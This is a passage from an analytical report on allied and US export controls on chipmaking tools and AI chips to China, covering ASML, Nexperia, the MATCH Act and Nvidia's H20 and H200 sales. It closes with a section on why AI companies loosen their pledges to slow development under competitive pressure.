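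The machines the rules left out mattered more than the gap before the rules took effect. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, so most of them arrived after the controls began. The 2023 Dutch rule covered only the best DUV models, and Chinese factories could still make fairly advanced chips with the others. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion.

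South Korea and Taiwan presented a different problem because Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had built large factories in China that would have decayed without new equipment. The Biden administration gave all three companies waivers to bring in all but the most advanced restricted technology. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the administration put the coalition's solidarity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness. South Korea had no comparable export law, so Washington had little to offer it except relief from American rules. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced the open-ended waivers with permission the companies must renew each year, which gives Washington more control and the companies less certainty.

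### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the hundred in every vehicle. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States placed on its Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the same restrictions to Nexperia because Wingtech owned it.

The next day the Dutch government used a law from 1952 to give itself a veto over Nexperia's major decisions. It said that the company was badly governed and that essential technology might leave Europe. A Dutch court then suspended the Chinese chief executive. The government denied acting under American pressure, but court records showed that American officials had told it in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

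On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of the company's chips, from exporting. Within weeks Honda had halted a factory in Mexico, and European carmakers were warning of stoppages. China began allowing exports again after its truce with the United States, which also suspended the Affiliates Rule. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

The Netherlands thus suffered retaliation in a dispute that the United States settled with China without it. The Dutch government had made its own decision, so it cannot blame Washington for the whole episode. But the episode gives other allies a reason to doubt that the United States will still be enforcing a rule after they have taken losses to comply with it.

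### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close the gaps between American and allied controls. Its main target is machines for DUV immersion lithography, in which a thin layer of water between lens and wafer allows finer patterns. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban sales of these machines to anyone in China and restrict nearly everything sold to Huawei and the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC.

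Under the Senate version of the bill, described in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), Washington would first try to persuade the allies to adopt comparable restrictions. The Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign machines itself if the allies had not adopted such restrictions after 150 days and officials found that diplomacy had been exhausted and that more delay would harm national security.

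The U.S. House version, Representative Michael Baumgartner's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies more time. It went before the Foreign Affairs Committee in April, and the committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50.

| | Senate version | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
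| Servicing at listed Chinese factories | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence |

If the president signed the bill in late December, 150 days would run out in late May 2027 and 240 days in August. Either period would give Chinese companies time to stockpile again. The House text allows an extension only if officials report what they have done to prevent stockpiling and certify that the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

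Several other provisions of the House text address less visible forms of defection. An ally that complies can escape the American controls on its exports, but Commerce must reimpose those controls within 60 days if the ally later weakens its own rules, including by granting licences too freely. Officials may not use an extension to accept allied rules with less practical effect than American ones. The text also exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which would write the substance of the South Korean and Taiwanese waivers into law even though the bill is meant to limit exceptions.

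#### The dispute over servicing

A lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment by engineers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that American rules already stop the toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from servicing equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while the Netherlands and Japan still allow ASML and Tokyo Electron to do so. The act's sponsors see this as both unfair to American companies and a gap in the controls.

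Servicing also gives governments influence over machines that China already has. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that without ASML's maintenance, output quality at Chinese factories would start to decline within 12 to 18 months. Opponents reply that customers cut off from servicing would learn to do without ASML. Hindustan Times quotes a lithography specialist who expects a Chinese company to hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

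Early versions of the bill would have refused all such servicing licences. In the version that negotiators approved for the defence bill, toolmakers need American permission but face no outright ban, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The change is a real concession to ASML, but it also returns the decision to officials, who may grant licences company by company. Each licence they grant to an ally's toolmaker will give Applied Materials or Lam grounds to ask for the same.

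#### How much ASML stands to lose

News reports disagree about how much of its 2025 revenue ASML earned in China. IO+ and Caixin Global (2026) give 33 percent, while Zhang gives 29.1 percent, because they use different measures. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* shows that 33 percent is China's share of machine sales, which made up 75 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue.

| 2025 | Total | China's share | Sales to China |
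|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | About €24.5 billion | 33% | About €8.1 billion |
| All sales, including servicing and upgrades | €32.7 billion | 29.1% | About €9.5 billion |

The difference, about €1.4 billion, is what Chinese customers paid for servicing, upgrades and other extras. It is close to the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue that commentators usually cite, according to IO+.

China's share of ASML's sales is falling. ASML expects it to be about 20 percent in 2026, on total revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion, according to Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. That would still be almost €9 billion, so sales to China are shrinking only slightly while the AI boom leads other customers to buy far more. The boom has made any lost sales to China a smaller share of ASML's business. ASML is also struggling to meet demand, so it could often sell a machine barred from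 China to another customer.

Analysts' estimates of the damage to ASML vary with what they assume the law will stop. *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik* reports that Bernstein puts 16 percent of current revenue at risk if China can buy no DUV immersion machines, while JPMorgan expects a loss of around 10 percent. According to IO+, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a servicing ban alone could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. That would be more than three times the €1.4 billion Chinese customers paid for everything other than machines in 2025, so the figure is probably for a wider ban.

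Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron earn a larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times. American toolmakers therefore bear costs too, and they have good reason to want any American restriction to bind their competitors. The House text serves that interest by stating that nothing in it directs officials to impose controls that allies do not match.

#### The case for the bill and the case against it

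The sponsors argue that China uses DUV machines to make advanced AI chips without EUV machines. SMIC uses them to make Huawei's Ascend processors. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. On this view, the Netherlands will lose the Chinese sales it is protecting anyway. Senator Pete Ricketts answered "no" when asked whether he would soften the bill to protect European industry, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico.

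ASML draws the opposite conclusion from the same fear. Its managers say that tighter curbs would speed up China's development of rival machines. Bernstein estimates that Chinese companies' share of China's market for chipmaking tools has risen from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter. This growth happened under the existing controls, so it fits either argument. The controls may have sped it up, but Beijing was funding Chinese toolmakers anyway.

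A ban on DUV sales would also affect far more than AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and the same machines make ordinary memory, which is already scarce. Hindustan Times reports that only about 40 percent of the advanced chips China makes with DUV machines are usable, against a normal 80 percent. It concludes that the ban would hurt Western companies and do little to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. The low yield can also support the sponsors' case, because China needs many more machines to make the same number of usable chips, so each machine withheld matters more.

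The Dutch government objects first to the method. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, has said that the United States "is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. Europeans also see a double standard, because Washington lets Nvidia sell some AI chips to China.

On 30 November EU trade ministers raised the matter with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch. Germany has an industrial stake because Zeiss makes ASML's optics and Trumpf makes its lasers. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". French trade minister Nicolas Forissier said that the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt European companies, according to The Straits Times'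 *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. Šefčovič privately urged the ministers to keep their tone restrained because he feared a backlash in Washington.

Japan has said less in public, although the bill would also restrict Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon. After talks in Congress, Japanese officials had the impression that the sponsors might compromise on the bill's broader provisions.

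China has called the proposal "technological terrorism". Under its new decrees, foreign companies that break contracts to obey another country's sanctions could face heavy penalties, IO+ reports, so ASML might have to break one country's law to obey another's. Beijing could also restrict raw materials again. Yet when the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing on 25 November, the two governments agreed to continue discussing export restrictions.

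#### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The sponsors attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In early December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the act. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. Eastland reports that the act changed little in the negotiations. Congress has not yet published the final text of the defence bill, and neither chamber has held its final vote.

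The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Rob Jetten will appeal directly to Congress about the bill. He also plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, by which time Congress may have voted. The White House has told the EU that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration did not want it. If the bill passes, Sjoerdsma intends to ask the administration not to enforce it. If the administration agreed, the coalition's leader would be quietly defecting at an ally's request. This would be harder than dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, because an agency wrote that rule, whereas the MATCH Act would be a law with deadlines and mandatory reports to Congress.

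The opinion piece *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by Amuse on X, argues that the president bargains better without a deadline because he can accept a partial offer in return for something else. The counter-argument comes from the allies' experience with Nexperia. Governments that expect Washington to trade its controls away have little reason to bear the economic cost of their own, and a law would make such trades harder, though the House text expires after five years.

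### Why the chip coalition is harder to hold together

CoCom and the chip coalition both depended on a few allied countries making almost all of the best equipment. Lind and Mastanduno argue that cooperation was easier during the Cold War in most other respects.

| | CoCom | Chip coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Nearly every member belonged to a military alliance against the Soviet Union | The US and Japan see a direct rival; the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China |
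| Trade with the target | At most 10 percent of members' trade | China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Institutions | Regular meetings, common lists, decisions for all members at once | Separate deals between Washington and each government |

Allies that depend on trade with China have more to earn by selling to it, and China has ways to punish them if they refuse. The Soviet Union could offer contracts but had few goods essential to Western factories, whereas China supplies most of the world's graphite, gallium and several other critical minerals. European concern about China's support for Russia's war in Ukraine has only partly narrowed the difference in threat perception.

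Some experts have therefore proposed a new CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it, because a formal body would force governments such as South Korea's to choose sides in public, and some might decline. They also expect Washington to use it for aims beyond security, as it did in 1982. CoCom's history supports both sides. Its common lists kept members from undercutting one another during the months between national announcements, but its exceptions procedure let every member see what exemptions the others received.

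One argument against this pessimism is that the coalition has held on EUV machines, where it matters most. The Netherlands has not let ASML sell one to China since 2019, through a pandemic, two changes of US administration and repeated Chinese protests. In June 2026, American officials raised the possibility that ASML had shipped one there, which the company denied. SMIC's yields are low partly because it lacks these machines.

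The restriction on EUV machines has succeeded, but it is also the easiest case. Only ASML makes the machines, so no rival can take the sales it gives up, and suppliers face no prisoner's dilemma. ASML had never delivered an EUV machine to China, so no factory there depended on one and no jobs in Veldhoven depended on Chinese orders for them. Since then, chipmakers elsewhere have wanted as many as ASML could build. The restriction has probably cost the Netherlands little in most years, so it does not show what a coalition member would do if the cost were high.

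DUV is the harder case, and there the Dutch have tightened their controls, contrary to the prediction that coalitions only loosen. In September 2024 the Netherlands brought two more DUV models under its own licensing. From April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*, it also restricted some measuring and inspection tools. It had a motive besides security for the DUV rule, because Washington had already claimed the right to license the two models, and Dutch rules returned that decision to The Hague. Supporters of voluntary coordination can point out that both steps came without a deadline from Congress. The sponsors answer that China more than doubled its stock of DUV machines while the allies were taking those steps.

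## How the United States loosened its own chip controls under pressure

The United States was the first member of the coalition to loosen its chip limits, even though it valued them the most. Between July 2025 and January 2026, it let Nvidia resume sales of one AI chip to China, suspended the Affiliates Rule, and agreed to license a much stronger chip, while the Netherlands and Japan kept their controls on chipmaking machines.

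There are three common explanations for why the United States loosened its chip controls. China may have forced the change by withholding minerals, Nvidia may have secured it by lobbying to regain a lost market, or officials may have sincerely judged that selling older chips would keep China dependent on American technology. All three could be partly true, but they imply different things about the timing, the terms of sale and how China would respond.

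### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers, with computing power below the limits Washington set in October 2023. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell even this chip to China, because a buyer might use it in a supercomputer. The following week Nvidia warned investors that it might lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders it could no longer use. Three months later the administration reversed course and assured Nvidia that sales could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

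In August the administration allowed Nvidia and its competitor AMD to sell such chips to China on the condition that they give the Treasury 15 percent of the revenue. The political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman (2026) writes in *A Strategy of Extraction* that President Trump first asked for 20 percent but accepted 15 after negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Few Chinese customers went back to buying Nvidia's H20. At the end of July, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in the chip, and Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) puts H20 sales at about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion.

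### Rare earths and the truce of autumn 2025

Beijing also controls materials that American industry needs. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world.

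The two governments escalated again that autumn, beginning with Washington's Affiliates Rule. On 9 October Beijing extended its rare-earth controls to some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material, an extraterritorial control much like the American ones. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, but on 30 October he and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and Beijing did the same with its October controls and the 2024 minerals ban.

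Each side gave up only its newest measures. China kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The United States kept its older chip controls.

When the year ended, BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 without giving a substantive reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule's text remains in the regulations, and BIS can reinstate it without further notice. China's pause on its October rare-earth controls ends on the same day, but its pause on the minerals ban runs until 27 January. If Washington let its suspension lapse, Beijing would have 17 days to decide whether to cut off gallium again.

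The United States has agreed with its allies to withhold technology from China. Under the truce, it has also agreed with China to hold back some of its controls as long as China does the same. Any new chip control that strengthens the coalition with its allies therefore puts the truce at risk.

### The H200 decision and the January rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that he had told Xi that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20 and was less outdated than its age suggests. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI computing clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation at the time, according to Asianet Newsable.

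BIS turned the announcement into policy with its January 2026 rule on case-by-case review. Financial Express (2026) lists the conditions:

- Exports must not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the quantity shipped to American customers for use at home. If American customers received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000.
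- Chinese buyers must screen their own customers and follow other compliance procedures.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The government collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

The last condition explains the chips' odd route. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charges for the chips as imports. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States, pays the tariff and sends them on to China. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described closed-door testimony about this from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in December 2026. According to Meeks, quoted in The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Trump personally negotiated the government's share with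 Huang. Teter had warned Nvidia that it could not lawfully hand over part of its profits, and the tariff was the way around this. Meeks is a political opponent of the president and was summarizing the testimony, but his account is consistent with how Trump and Huang settled the 15 percent share in August 2025.

### Many approvals and few deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that are normally confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) names some of the buyers.

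| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and BIS marked the transactions "Approved, not shipped". China agreed in January to import several hundred thousand H200s, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which cites Reuters. But by May Nvidia had delivered none, because the approved companies had pulled back from the purchases after guidance from the Chinese government.

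Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Mast's committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries in August, after Beijing began issuing import licences case by case. Most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which cannot supply the power to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

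Several large internet companies eventually received about 10,000 H200s each. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that some 600,000 were in Hong Kong by early November, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia's licensed sales of all Hopper products to China totaled $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 a chip, that would pay for at most 96,000 H200s. Either Nvidia sold most of the Hong Kong stock in other quarters, or it had not yet recorded the sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

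Beijing limited imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors and reportedly suspects that chips passing through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. In December 2025 regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed. The regulators considered allowing imports only by companies that also invested in Chinese chips such as Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

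### A new rule, a halt and a summit

Washington tightened its controls on 16 November 2026 with the BIS rule on remote access to chips abroad. Nvidia announced its halt the next day. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, left licensed Hopper products for China out of the sales forecast and gave no reason.

Huang had resigned the week before, after reports about his private life raised national security concerns. The board reinstated him on 23 November at Trump's public urging. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Trump also said that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of export control compliance.

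Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced nothing about chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China's account of the meeting called for cooperation on AI safety and did not mention American chip restrictions. The two governments promised an action plan for a stable relationship.

### Did China force the change?

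The models described so far include punishment by other members for leaving a limit, but not punishment by China for keeping one. In the earlier example of a leader and two allies, the leader got 12 from mutual restraint, 8 from selling alone and 4 if everyone sold. Suppose Chinese mineral restrictions reduce its payoff by 7 in every round in which it keeps the limit. Restraint is then worth only 5, so the leader leaves, because it gains 3 now and loses only 1.5 later. If the restrictions reduced its payoff by 6, it would stay, because leaving would gain 2 and lose 3. The target of a limit therefore has to do a lot of damage to break one that the leader values highly.

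The Affiliates Rule fits this explanation best. The rule was in force for about six weeks, and the two governments openly traded its suspension for the suspension of China's rare-earth controls. The H20 reversal fits reasonably well. China's restrictions on seven rare earths did not deter Washington at first, and it stopped H20 sales five days later. But American manufacturers then ran short of rare-earth magnets, and in June China agreed to resume approving exports. When H20 sales resumed in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the agreement on magnets.

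The H200 decision is harder to explain as a response to Chinese pressure. It came more than five weeks after the Busan truce, and Beijing announced no concession in return. If China had demanded the chips in exchange for minerals, it would presumably have let its companies import them. Beijing may have wanted the option of buying later, or valued the precedent, but it did not act as if it badly needed the chips.

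In 2026, fear of retaliation seems mainly to have delayed new limits. Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China at least three times, in May, in August and on 5 November, according to sources cited by Caputo and Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The Commerce Department did not act. The main target was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities have been investigating since 2024 on suspicion of smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned that tighter restrictions could start a trade war, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. A department spokesperson denied that the Treasury secretary had confronted Lutnick, but did not immediately comment on the other claims.

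The 16 November rule tested Lutnick's warning. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended its suspension of the minerals ban. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and Beijing again reserved the right to respond.

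In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said China was cautious because officials in Beijing saw that the new curbs came from divisions within the administration and preferred to protect their relationship with Trump. Reimposing rare-earth controls would have destroyed the truce. By early December, the United States had tightened a major control without losing access to Chinese minerals. But the suspensions expire in January, and Beijing may be waiting until then.

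### Nvidia's lobbying and its lost sales

Nvidia's federal lobbying spending rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, according to Bauerle Danzman. The New Republic reports that Huang told members of Congress the company had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project before the administration allowed H200 sales. The timing does not prove that the gift influenced the decision, but few companies can negotiate export control terms directly with the president, as Huang did twice.

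Officials also worked closely with Nvidia on the conditions. According to a committee summary of Teter's testimony, described in Khaleej Times's *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), the Commerce Department shared its draft conditions with Nvidia in early 2026. Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits, and Teter presented the Chinese companies' position to American agencies on a call. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits. The department replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants and that the final ones protected national security.

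Once applications arrived, Kessler pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

What Nvidia stood to gain is less obvious. Asianet Newsable gives its revenue from China, including Hong Kong.

| Year | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
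| 2022 | $5.8 billion | 21.5% |
| 2023 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2024 | $17.1 billion | 13% |
| 2025 (nine months) | $11.3 billion | 7.6% |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but China's share of the company's total revenue fell because sales elsewhere grew even faster. The controls slowed Nvidia's growth in China, but the company was never short of customers.

A seller with more orders than chips loses little by giving up a market, because it can sell the same chips elsewhere. Nvidia's licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of its revenue for the quarter. TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips on the same generation of process, so making more H200s for China could mean fewer Blackwells for other customers. In the model's terms, T is barely higher than C for such a supplier, as it was for memory makers during the shortage.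 Nvidia could therefore halt its Chinese sales in November 2026 at very little cost.

Nvidia and the investment bank Jefferies disagree about the effect of the November rule, which also covers data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers. Jefferies estimated that the rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That would be 10 to 14 percent of that revenue at the current rate. Kress replied that the backlog of orders was large enough that the rule would not affect total revenue. Both could be right at different times, because the rule could reduce revenue once the backlog runs out.

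Nvidia was more likely lobbying for its future position in China than for immediate sales. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If Huawei supplied all of China for several years, it could use the revenue to improve its chips and then compete with Nvidia in other countries.

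Lobbying explains the timing of the H200 decision better than Chinese pressure does, since Huang had lobbied for months beforehand. It does not explain which chips the administration allowed, because Nvidia also asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China and Trump never granted it.

### The argument that sales keep China dependent

Supporters of the H200 decision argue that a complete ban gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market, because companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei or Cambricon. Those sales give the Chinese firms the money and experience they need to catch up. Engineers who write programs for Nvidia's chips also have to rework them to use another company's. Supporters say that selling older chips keeps those engineers on American technology while the newest chips stay out of reach.

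Officials appear to have believed this. Kessler said in January that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, and Lutnick had argued in July 2025 that selling China weaker chips would get its developers used to American products. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?*, which draws on the Axios reporting, Huang had largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that such sales serve national security. Sincere judgement and lobbying are hard to separate here, because officials can honestly hold a view they heard mainly from the company that profits from it.

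Beijing limited imports of the H200 even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. This is the best evidence for the policy's defenders, because it suggests that Beijing too expected American chips to hold back Chinese chipmakers. But it also undermines the policy, because China cannot become dependent on chips it does not buy. According to James, Chinese chips already dominated the domestic market by August 2026.

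The terms of sale also fit the argument poorly. The 25 percent charge makes the H200 more expensive relative to Huawei's chips, and routing the chips through the United States to collect it gave Beijing a reason to suspect tampering. The H20 ban of April 2025 had also shown Chinese buyers that Washington could cut off their supply without warning, and buyers who know that will want a second supplier. The 50 percent cap and the ban on newer chips fit the argument better, since they limit how much computing power China gains.

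Critics point to the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and together they were approved to buy 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. The list does not prohibit sales, but Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether the department had seriously reviewed the security risks. Khaleej Times also cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American export blacklist. According to Meeks, Teter knew of no checks by Nvidia on where the H200s went after shipment.

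The critics make a strong case about the risk, but the harm so far is probably smaller than the approvals suggest. Most of the chips apparently never reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing restricted access to its market. If it lifted those restrictions, only the American conditions would limit the sales, and conditions on who may use the chips have little effect if nobody checks where they went.

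### The view from the Netherlands and Japan

Bauerle Danzman asked in June 2026 why the Dutch or the Japanese should keep giving up sales to support a policy that Washington was undermining. Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines are meant to stop China from making chips like the H200. If China can buy those chips from Nvidia, the controls achieve less but cost ASML and Tokyo Electron just as much. In the example of the leader and two allies, an exception for one member made restraint less valuable to another. The same reasoning applies when the leader exempts itself.

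Her argument is about incentives, and neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government had repealed its controls by early December 2026. This may be partly because few H200s reached China. Both governments have also had to consider what Washington might do to their companies if they dropped the controls.

The exception may widen. In November Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. By that reasoning, American chips become exportable as they age, but the MATCH Act would bar ASML from selling China a type of lithography machine that it first shipped about two decades ago.

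## Why AI companies loosen pledges to slow down

Since 2023 the leading companies that train AI models on these chips have published their own policies on when they would hold back a model as too dangerous, and in 2026 several of their leaders called for everyone to slow down together. No law required the first of these policies, so the companies can rewrite them. When they do, they usually cite competition.

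### What a company loses by waiting

A developer that delays a model while its rivals carry on will lose some customers to whoever has the better product. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a November 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors have also funded growth. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that while the leaders of Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were calling for restraint, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and xAI had already raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development.

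Companies do not always lose staff by being cautious. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says that rivals then take more interest in those practices. Racing can also drive people away. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers resigned with warnings about safety around the time of Amodei's September essay.

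Computing is AI developers' largest fixed expense. They rent much of it under *take-or-pay* contracts, which oblige the customer to pay whether or not it uses the machines. CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, announced in March 2025 that OpenAI would pay it up to $11.9 billion over five years. That September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had signed a contract with Oracle for about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027. The table spreads each total evenly over the contract's term, although real payments usually start low and rise as new buildings open.

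| OpenAI's contract | Average payment per year | Paid for a quarter of the capacity, idle for a year | The same quarter, idle for six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $2.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.07 billion |
| Oracle | $60 billion | $15 billion | $1.7 billion |

These sums overstate what a slowdown would cost. OpenAI owes the money either way, so holding back costs it only what the chips would otherwise have earned. A company that stops training can use its chips to serve customers, give them to its safety researchers or try to sublet them, and it should find takers while computing is scarce. The risk of idle chips is therefore a strong argument against halting nearly everything but a weak one against a narrower limit. Anthropic, for example, now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on later models. It exempts safety work, and its chips can stay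 in use during the wait.

The contracts matter more because they make it harder for a company to wait. A developer that must pay billions of dollars every year cannot go long without a competitive product, much as the nearly bankrupt members of price-fixing cartels could not wait for later profits.

### How a lead pays for caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit, and a disaster leaves all the teams with nothing.

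If the teams know one another's capabilities and care only about winning, the runner-up will give up all its safety if that lets it win. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the runner-up valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, it would take fewer risks to win, and the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6 and still win.

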